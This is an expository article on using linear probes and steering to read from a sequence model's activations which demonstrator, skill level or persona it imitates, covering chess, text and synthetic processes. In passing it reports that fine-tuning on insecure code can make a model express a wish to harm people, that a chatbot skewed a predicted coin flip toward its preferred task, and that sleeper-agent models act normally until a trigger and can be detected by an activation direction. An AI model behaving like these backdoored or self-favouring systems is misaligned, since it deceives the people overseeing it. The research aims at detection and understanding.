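# Reading from a sequence model's activations which demonstrator it is imitating

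## What it means to imitate one demonstrator among many, and what a probe measures

A sequence model is a program that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a chess game. If a model has learned from the games of both beginners and masters, its prediction for the next move should depend on who is playing, because a beginner may overlook a threat that a master would answer at once. The model isn't told who the players are, but the first twenty moves of a game hold clues, such as an early queen move or a pawn lost for nothing, and a model that picked up on them would predict better. Researchers want to know whether models do this, and whether a person could then tell from the numbers inside the model which player its predictions follow.

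A demonstrator is a person or agent whose recorded behaviour is in the training data. Each demonstrator has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In offline training, a model learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never acts in the environment itself. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which the model assigns probabilities to the possible next actions and training makes the action the demonstrator took more probable. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to human chess games from the website Lichess, writing each game as a string of characters and leaving out the players' ratings. Training a language model on human writing is the same procedure, with words as the actions and authors as the demonstrators. In both cases the demonstrator is a latent variable, something that shaped the data but does not appear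 in it.

Most of the models at issue are transformers, the network design behind current chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in the chess case, single characters) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

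$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. The stream at any layer is therefore the original input vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. Whatever an early layer has worked out about the player has to travel through this stream to reach the prediction, which makes it the obvious place to look.

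### Identity, skill and intent

An experimenter might look in the activations for the demonstrator's identity (which individual is acting), skill (how good that individual is) or intent (what goal the individual has). These properties can vary independently. Two players of equal strength can have different habits, and one strong player may try to win today and to lose on purpose tomorrow. But the properties can also be correlated in a particular dataset. If the only master in a test set always plays the same opening, a classifier can score well on "skill" by detecting the opening. The opening is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that correlates with the label in the test data but is not the property the experimenter wants to read. Intent is the hardest of the three to study, because game records usually include names and ratings but seldom goals.

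For text, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out what reading intent could mean. In the belief-desire-intention model, which Andreas takes from philosophy, an author has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should turn out. From these the author forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I).$$

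Training supplies only $U$, but Andreas claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text. Andreas also claims that these representations causally affect what the model writes next, as an author's intentions do.

A toy experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas generated an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten propositions from one author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A small recurrent network (an older design that carries a single state from token to token) learned to predict the articles without any author labels. A linear classifier reading the network's state at the fifth token correctly identified the author type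 in 98% of new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time and type O text otherwise. The network learned to keep each article consistent, but no one set of beliefs describes it because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

The closest case in real text that Andreas reviews is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single number in its state predicted whether a reviewer's rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, and fixing that number at an extreme value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas cautions that the known cases cover only narrow aspects of belief or intent, which are useful for particular tasks but nothing like a complete model of an author.

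*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, applies the same idea to chatbots. A model that has only learned to predict text can simulate many personas, meaning the characters in whose voices it writes. Developers then train this base model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". In the paper's account, the base model starts with a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example raises the weight of the characters who would have given that response and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation can shift again. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, because somebody who plants vulnerabilities in code is more likely than most to be malicious.

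As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how complete the account is. On one view they discuss, the network is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. On the opposite view, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask, so even a perfect reading of the persona would miss what drives the behaviour. One of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network speaks in one voice at a time, because the Assistant's preferences showed up in a prediction of the user's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude prefers and one that it avoids, and they cut the text off before the result. The model filled in the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes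 about equal odds.

### One demonstrator or a blend

A model need not settle on anybody. It could mix all its demonstrators together and imitate no one in particular. Zhang and colleagues work out the extreme case. Let $k$ demonstrators have policies $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and suppose that in each situation $x$ a demonstrator picked at random supplies the action $y$. The predictor that fits such data best is the plain average,

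$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

Keeping track of the demonstrator would be useless here, because $x$ holds no clue to who acted.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average can never do better than the best demonstrator, but a sharpened version of it can. If the model samples at a low "temperature", so that it almost always plays the move with the highest average probability, the result amounts to a majority vote in which the other players outvote one player's blunder. Networks trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached about 1500 this way, though a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. A model's playing strength is therefore a poor guide to whom it imitates.

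Real games break the assumption behind the plain average, since the same person makes all of White's moves. One can cover everything between a pure blend and a pure imitation by letting the weights vary with the situation:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x)\, f_i(y \mid x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x) = 1.$$

A model imitates one demonstrator when its weight on that demonstrator is close to 1, and blends them when the weights are all about equal. The weight may also be concentrated on a group, such as all the weak players who like to attack, in which case a probe might recover the demonstrator's skill but not their identity. An ideal predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A trained network does not have to compute anything in this form, so experiments are needed to find out whether its activations represent anything like these weights.

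### How a linear probe works

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that an experimenter trains on the activations of a network while leaving the network itself alone. In the chess case, the experimenter runs the network over several thousand games and saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer after move twenty. Each vector gets a label from the player's rating, say "weak" or "strong". A linear probe then predicts the label as

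$$\hat y = g(Wh + b).$$

$W$ holds one row of weights per label, $b$ is a set of offsets, and $g$ (normally the softmax function) turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The experimenter fits $W$ and $b$ on some of the games and measures accuracy on the rest. With two labels, the probe compares a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ with a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction $h$ lies. To predict the rating itself, the experimenter drops the softmax and fits an ordinary linear regression.

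Probe scores vary considerably from layer to layer, so trying every layer on the test games and reporting the best score gives a number that is too high. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

### Three claims and the controls they need

A high score on the test games is compatible with three claims of increasing strength: the input contains information about the demonstrator, the activations make that information linearly readable, and the model uses it, meaning that its predictions would change if the information did. People often infer the stronger claims from the weaker ones, but each requires different checks.

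A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot hold more information about the player than the moves do. A probe should therefore be compared with a classifier that sees only the input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for text by counting how often each word occurs in a prompt, giving less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fitting the same kind of classifier to these counts as to the activations. If the counts do as well as the probe, the probe may have found nothing beyond vocabulary. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat word counts only modestly before the model had written out its reasoning, and by a wide margin afterwards. The counts covered only the prompt, however, so part of that wide margin may come from the words of the reasoning. *Excess Separability* (2026) sets a stricter standard for labels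 that come from two different sets of items, such as two demonstrators' records. It requires the probe to beat the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the sets.

Andreas's probe scored 98%, about what the best possible guesser would score if the two sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition. Under these assumptions, an O author's first five propositions all fall in the same set with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$, and the author looks like an A or a B only in that case. O authors write a third of the articles, so the best guesser is wrong in 1/48 of cases. A simple tally of propositions would have done just as well. The probe does establish that the network's activations at the fifth token still held the equivalent of that tally.

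A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what is linearly readable from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained them again after assigning every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. A probe can solve the random version only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the activations. This is the main reason for preferring linear probes. The equivalent test in chess is to label each player "strong" or "weak" at random. If a probe also learns these labels and predicts them correctly in new games by the same players, it is recognising individuals.

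One can also shuffle the labels between games, which should reduce the probe's accuracy to chance. Because a player stays the same throughout a game, the labels must be swapped between whole games rather than single moves. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles entire label sequences in this way. On a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, probes with shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, compared with at least 99.97% for probes with the real labels.

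Shuffling does not reveal whether *training* made the information readable. For that one needs a probe on a randomly initialised network, which has the same design but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In one test, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model. Compared with probes on 100 random versions of BERT, none of the layers stood out. The comparison counts how many of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the real one:

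$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random score} \ge \text{real score}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With $B = 100$, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Networks can pass this test. For example, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places did clearly better on the last layers of a trained model than on random layers given the same word vectors. But the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have attributed that share to the layers above.

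The remaining check on readability is to test the probe on demonstrators held out of its training data. If the same players appear in the training and test games, a probe for skill can succeed by identifying each player and matching them to a rating learned in training. Testing on new players rules this out. A probe for identity cannot be tested this way, because it cannot predict a person who was absent from its training labels, so the experimenter has to hold out something else, such as openings or topics. In all of these tests, failure is less informative than success, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

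No probe score can settle whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the network and the probe learn in separate steps, and that nothing in the probe's training checks what the network does with that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a given property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property. Likewise, a probe might be able to identify the player from the activations of a chess model that blends all its players, even if the model never uses that information.

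The check is to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

and looks at whether behaviour changes as predicted. The direction $v$ can be the probe's own weights, or the average activation for strong players minus the average for weak ones. Andreas's 89% comes from an intervention of this general kind. Barez and colleagues treat a consistent effect as evidence of causal influence but warn that steering may disturb several things at once, and that a direction found on one set of data may fail on another. In chess the two directions of steering are not equally informative. Almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, so weaker play after steering towards "weak" proves little, while stronger play after steering towards "strong" is hard to get by accident.

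One can also delete the direction and see what the model loses, but finding no loss is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because large networks contain a lot of duplicated information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Forcing one unit to 0 leaves the output correct because the other unit still carries the input.

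Some purposes require only that the information be readable. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The researchers computed a direction from the difference in activations between answering "yes" and answering "no" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" This direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The fitting examples did not contain the trigger, so a classifier that counts words could not have learned to detect it from them. The direction works well as an alarm, but it is weaker evidence that anyone has read the model's intent. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves attribute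 the result to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many other directions would separate them too.

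## Why predicting actions leads a model to infer who is acting

Suppose that someone picks a demonstrator $k$ with probability $P(k)$ before each game, and that this demonstrator then makes all the moves for one side. Let $h$ be the game so far, $x$ the present situation, and $\pi_k(a \mid x)$ the probability that demonstrator $k$ takes action $a$ there. The record does not name the demonstrator, so the probability of the next action is an average over everyone who might be playing:

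$$P(a \mid x, h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, \pi_k(a \mid x).$$

Each weight in this blend is the probability that a particular demonstrator is playing, given the game so far.

The formula assumes that a demonstrator's choice depends only on the situation $x$, so if players get tired, $x$ has to include how long they have been playing. It also assumes that the situation provides no further evidence about who is playing. This can fail in chess if a website pairs players of similar strength, because a strong reply from the opponent then suggests that the player is strong too. We can account for this by also counting the opponent's moves as evidence.

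Training pushes a model towards this sum whatever its architecture. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) splits the training loss into one term per position. Each term is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities given everything before that position. A model that perfectly fits data from several demonstrators must therefore make the same predictions as someone inferring which demonstrator is acting.

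The weights change after each action by Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid h, x, a) = \frac{P(k \mid h)\, \pi_k(a \mid x)}{\sum_j P(j \mid h)\, \pi_j(a \mid x)}.$$

Take an expert who finds the best move with probability 0.8 and a novice who finds it with probability 0.5. Either is equally likely to be playing, and the only clue is whether each move was the best one. A best move multiplies the odds on the expert by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Any other move multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If eight of the first ten moves were best, the odds are

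$$\frac{P(\text{expert} \mid h)}{P(\text{novice} \mid h)} = 1.6^8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 6.9,$$

which makes the probability of the expert 6.9/7.9, or about 0.87. The predicted chance that the next move is best has meanwhile risen from 0.65 to 0.76.

Logarithms turn these products into sums, and with natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat. When the expert is playing, the average evidence per move is

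$$0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

A probability of 99% corresponds to log-odds of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ nats, so identifying an expert takes about 24 moves on average. A novice's moves provide slightly more evidence, 0.22 nats each, so identifying a novice takes about 21. Individual games vary a lot, and after 24 moves about 4% of experts will have played so badly that a novice still looks more likely.

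The same arithmetic limits a probe's accuracy. After ten moves, the most accurate rule is to guess "expert" if seven or more of them were best moves, which is right 85% of the time. A probe on activations computed from those ten moves can't do better on average. If one scored 95% on real games, it would have to be using another cue, possibly a shortcut.

A predictor that ignored the history would put 0.65 on the best move forever. It would lose about 0.05 nats per move more than a predictor given the player's identity, which would itself lose about 0.6. The Bayesian predictor loses at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats more than the informed predictor over the *whole game*, however long, because it always gives the full sequence at least half the probability that the right demonstrator's policy gives it. With $N$ equally likely demonstrators, the limit is $\ln N$, or $\ln N / \tau$ per move over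 $\tau$ moves. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists a bound of this form for mixtures of transformers. Inferring the demonstrator therefore reduces the loss, but the reduction can be small, and a model with limited capacity might use that capacity for something else.

Real skill varies by degree, and Riechers and colleagues studied the equivalent problem with coins, where each sequence comes from one coin and the coins have many different biases. As the number of coins grows, the excess uncertainty after $\ell$ flips approaches $1/(2\ell)$, so it halves each time the number of flips doubles. When they gave their trained transformers a fair coin, the loss rose at first because the first few flips of a fair coin look like flips of a biased one, which matches the theory.

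### Which demonstrators the data can separate

If two demonstrators would do the same thing in a situation, the action is no evidence about which of them is playing. An expert and a novice would both recapture a queen when no other move is sensible, so the recapture doesn't change the odds between them. If two players would act alike in every situation that has come up, their relative odds are the same as at the start. This matters most for inferring intent. A player who plans to lose on purpose from move thirty, and plays normally until then, produces the same first twenty-nine moves as an honest player of the same strength. Before move thirty, no probe can tell the two apart any better than guessing from the prior.

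A predictor also doesn't need to keep distinctions that never affect its predictions. Riechers and colleagues put two histories in the same "predictive state" if they lead to the same probabilities for the *entire* future. In the expert-and-novice example, the state depends only on how many moves there have been and how many were best, not on their order. Two histories can lead to the same prediction for the next action and still be in different states. Before a forced recapture, a history that points to an expert and one that points to a novice lead to the same next move, but the difference between them matters again on the move after. A predictor that updates a running memory would do worse later if it forgot that difference at the recapture.

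A model has to learn the policies from unlabelled games, and it can do so only because the demonstrator stays the same within a game. An even mix of experts, who find the best move 80% of the time, and novices, who find it 50% of the time, finds the best move 65% of the time overall. So does a population of identical players with skill 0.65. The two populations differ in how often two moves from the same game are both best, which is $(0.64 + 0.25)/2 = 0.445$ for the mixed population and $0.65^2 = 0.4225$ for the identical players. Recovering all three unknowns (the two skill levels and the share of experts) requires runs of at least three moves.

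Algorithms can recover hidden sources from unlabelled sequences in practice. In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) sorted short records from a grid world by which of two hidden sets of rules had produced them, with an average accuracy of 96.6%. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method, reached 73.2% when started from random guesses. But their sources were different environments, and different people acting in one environment may be harder to separate.

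Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves what such problems need in general, though with the roles reversed: the data name the demonstrator and hide the actions. Schur's example is a video of a television that keeps changing channel. From the video alone, nobody can tell whether a viewer is pressing buttons or the set is broken. If the channel changes at different rates for different viewers, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, then the viewers must be causing some of the changes. For demonstrator $e$, the next observation $o'$ follows

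$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\, \pi_e(a \mid o).$$

With one demonstrator, this equation has many solutions. If two outcomes each happen half the time, there may be two equally common actions that each guarantee a different outcome, or two that each make a different outcome 75% likely. Schur shows that choosing the fitting solution whose action effects are least spread out gives a unique answer under three conditions. There must be at least as many demonstrators as actions, their policies must spread widely over the possible mixtures of actions, and no action's effect may be a combination of the others'. If two actions have the same effect in some situation, no amount of data will distinguish them there.

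Even when all its assumptions hold, Schur's theorem recovers the actions but not their names, so a few labelled examples are needed to match each action to its name. Something similar applies to hidden demonstrators. A model might separate the experts' games from the novices' without anything in its training marking one group as expert, and the labels on a probe's training data then identify which group is which. But the theorem does not itself guarantee that a model can recover unnamed demonstrators from their actions.

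### Documents with hidden concepts

Language models face the same problem with documents instead of games. They can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this as inference about a hidden variable. In the paper's setup, each training document has a concept $\theta$, such as a topic or format. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. To continue a document well, a model must infer the document's concept, and the correct prediction is the mixture formula with concepts in place of demonstrators.

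The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. A biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while a prompt goes from a nationality straight to the next person's name. These jumps are improbable under every concept and could swamp the useful evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference succeeds anyway, as the number of examples grows, if for every wrong concept $\theta$

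$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the prompt's concept, $L$ is the length of an example, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence against a wrong concept $\theta$ from token $j$. This is the same quantity as the 0.19 nats per move in chess. The right-hand side bounds the misleading evidence from the jumps. When the condition fails, $\theta$ must predict nearly the same text as $\theta^*$, and Xie and colleagues show that the resulting error shrinks as the examples get longer.

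The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept occurs in training, that separators between examples do not strongly favour one concept, and that nothing in the prompt is impossible under the right concept. To test trained networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples did not help models trained on a single concept, and in-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from the training data.

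Two of their results fit the ideal picture less well. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33, but their accuracies on prompts were 81% and 85%. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but reached 96% accuracy. Models that predict ordinary documents almost equally well can evidently make quite different inferences on unusual ones. Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

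### When the model's own actions become evidence

So far the actions have come from a demonstrator. When a model generates actions, it samples one from its own prediction, adds it to the history, and predicts the next action as if a demonstrator had taken the sampled one.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how a model can mistake its own choice for an expert's. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that is trained on records of the expert but isn't told the prize's location correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as the expert's, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error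 a self-delusion.

The cure is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which say nothing about the hidden variable. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(k \mid a, o) \propto P(k)\, P(a \mid k)\, P(o \mid k, a), \qquad P(k \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(k)\, P(o \mid k, a).$$

The second leaves out $P(a \mid k)$, the evidence from the choice itself, and keeps the evidence from its consequences.

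If a model treats its own actions as the expert's, this false evidence can outweigh the feedback it gets from the environment. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, to a third of their previous value. But if the model counts its own pull as the expert's, that also multiplies the odds by six, so they double after an unrewarded pull. In two of the three runs shown for this way of updating, the model settled on a wrong arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, which are not evidence about which arm is best, all three runs ended up mostly on the best one.

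The consequences are different for the demonstrator's identity. Suppose a model plays chess, starting from the even prior of the earlier example. It plays a best move with probability 0.65, which raises the probability of the expert to 0.62. Otherwise, the probability of the expert falls to 0.29. The average is still 0.5, but over a long game the probability drifts to nearly 0 or nearly 1, and the model ends up playing consistently as one player or the other. (This would not be visible in a model that always played its most probable move, because the best move is the most probable one for both players.) Andreas describes the same process in text, where a language model starts without a commitment to any author and each sampled token adds information about the author. When Andreas sampled articles from the network trained on the artificial encyclopedia, 31% were consistent with a type A author,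 33% with type B and 36% only with type O, close to the equal shares in the training data.

The chess model benefits here from the "error" of treating its own moves as evidence of who is playing. If it treated them as interventions instead, it would stay at even odds between expert and novice and find the best move 65% of the time forever, which matches neither player. Similarly, an author who never settled on a set of beliefs would contradict themselves. The error is a problem when a model is supposed to continue as a particular person. If the chess model takes over after the expert has played ten moves, eight of them the best available, it has a 13% chance of eventually playing like the novice, purely because of its own sampling.

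In Bayesian prediction, the expected value of an updated probability equals its current value, which is known as the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) recounts evidence that large language models violate this property on data where order should not matter. The researchers who presented that evidence conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The Bayesian account is therefore best treated as an ideal that trained models may only approximate.

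More recorded data does not fix the delusion. Once the model does something the expert didn't do, the recording can't show how the expert would have continued, and splicing in another recording risks switching to a game with a different hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who is available to say what they would have done. The researchers expect the problem to be small when observations reveal the hidden variable anyway.

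*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related mistake about who will act *later*. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A model learns from players who choose at random, and the experimenters then ask it for a winner's moves. It opens with a heart two times in three because random players who open with a diamond usually fail to play two more, although the model itself would do so. The paper proves that repeatedly retraining the model on its own games leads to optimal play in the limit. In this game, each round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. Retraining also removes the self-delusion without needing an expert.

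Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured something similar in large language models. They asked models to keep a running sum over many turns, and replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, that were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors. A predictor that infers its author would behave this way, since wrong answers suggest an author who is bad at sums, but so would one that just copies patterns from its context, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so further training can evidently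 remove the effect.

### What to look for in the activations

According to the theory, if the model is close to ideal, a skill probe's reading should start at the prior, rise by 0.47 nats after each best move and fall by 0.92 nats after each miss. The reading should depend on the moves played, not on the player's label, so an expert having a terrible game should read as a novice. During generation, it should also respond to the model's own moves. No demonstrator is present then, so the reading measures whom the text so far resembles.

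The loss constrains only the predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that the network represents these numbers anywhere. A transformer can look back over the entire game at every position. When a recapture is forced, it could ignore the player's skill and then work it out from scratch on the next move. The argument about running memory therefore applies less strictly to a transformer than to a recurrent network.

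There is a partial argument for a linear form. A transformer's last layer produces a vector, and the scores for the possible next tokens are linear in that vector. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, use this to prove that, under certain conditions, the last-layer vector $f(x)$ is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the hidden concepts $c_i$ given the context:

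$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b.$$

The conditions include a perfect fit to the data, a sufficiently varied set of output tokens, and a context that, together with the next token, nearly determines the concept. The last condition fails in the example above, where the expert's probability after ten moves is only 0.87. If the model only had to predict whether the next move will be best, and gave the expert probability $w$, its final score would be $\ln\frac{0.5 + 0.3w}{0.5 - 0.3w}$. This score stays between 0 and 1.39, while the log odds on the expert can grow without limit. A linear probe on this score could still separate experts from novices, but it would estimate the strength of the evidence poorly.

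*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle et al., 2024) shows that, under suitable conditions, models with exactly the same output probabilities have the same linear properties. Linearity would then not be just an accident of one training run, but the output probabilities of two real models never match exactly. Neither theorem covers the middle layers, where most probing happens.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the additive rule on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in the voice of, say, a narcissist, and measured how often its next yes-or-no answer fitted that persona. They also steered it towards or away from the persona with strength $m$. The log odds of a fitting answer after $N$ examples closely followed

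$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The correlation between predicted and held-out results averaged 0.98 across five personas. The effects of steering and examples add, as they should if steering shifts the prior. But under the ideal rule for independent examples, evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$, whereas here each further example counts for less. Bigelow and colleagues took the exponent's form from earlier measurements and did not derive it from Bayes' rule.

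Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether such a model represents the persona non-linearly, barely represents it at all, or has a direction that a better method could find. They also inferred the odds from the model's answers and had no independent way to know the correct odds. Checking whether activations hold the correct probabilities requires data from a process the experimenter designed.

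## Experiments on synthetic data, where the right belief is known

An experimenter who designs the process behind the training data can compute the ideal belief at every step. Most experiments of this kind use a hidden Markov model with a few states, the type of process that generated Xie and colleagues' documents. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probabilities $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and goes to state $j$. An observer who knows these matrices can keep a belief state, a row $\eta$ of probabilities over the hidden states, and update it after each token:

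$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as for demonstrators, except that the hidden variable can change during a sequence.

The standard example is Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05. It then emits the token of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each other token with probability 0.075. Starting from equal odds, a single A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first number to 0.97, while a B changes the belief to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the B came before the A, the first two numbers would be swapped,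 so order matters here, unlike in the example of the expert and the novice. The beliefs that all possible sequences lead to form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle with one corner per state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most later studies share. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences, computed the ideal belief for every input, and fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers of the last residual stream to the three numbers of the belief. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, matching it more closely as training went on. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the predicted points fell at the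 centre of the triangle.

Mess3 is a weak test in one respect. As Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. In the example above, the probability that the next token is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_A$. A linear probe therefore cannot distinguish a belief about the hidden state from a forecast of the next token, which any good predictor must compute.

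Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a process without this property. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and starts again. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle a sequence began can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95. ($R^2$ is the share of variation explained, so 1 is a perfect fit.) They matched the distances between next-token forecasts with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens. But the regression recovered these distinctions only from the activations of all layers together, not from the last layer alone. In a chess model, by analogy, the last layer might hold little information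 about a player's skill just before a forced recapture, even if earlier layers hold a lot.

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets around this on Mess3. Its attention part computes approximately

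$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[ P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d) \big],$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each token adds its own correction to the starting belief, as if it were the only token in the sequence. Old tokens say less about the current state, and in Mess3 each correction shrinks by a factor of $1 - 3x$ per step, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state. With $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the trained network's attention to earlier tokens fell off at about this rate, almost regardless of which tokens they were.

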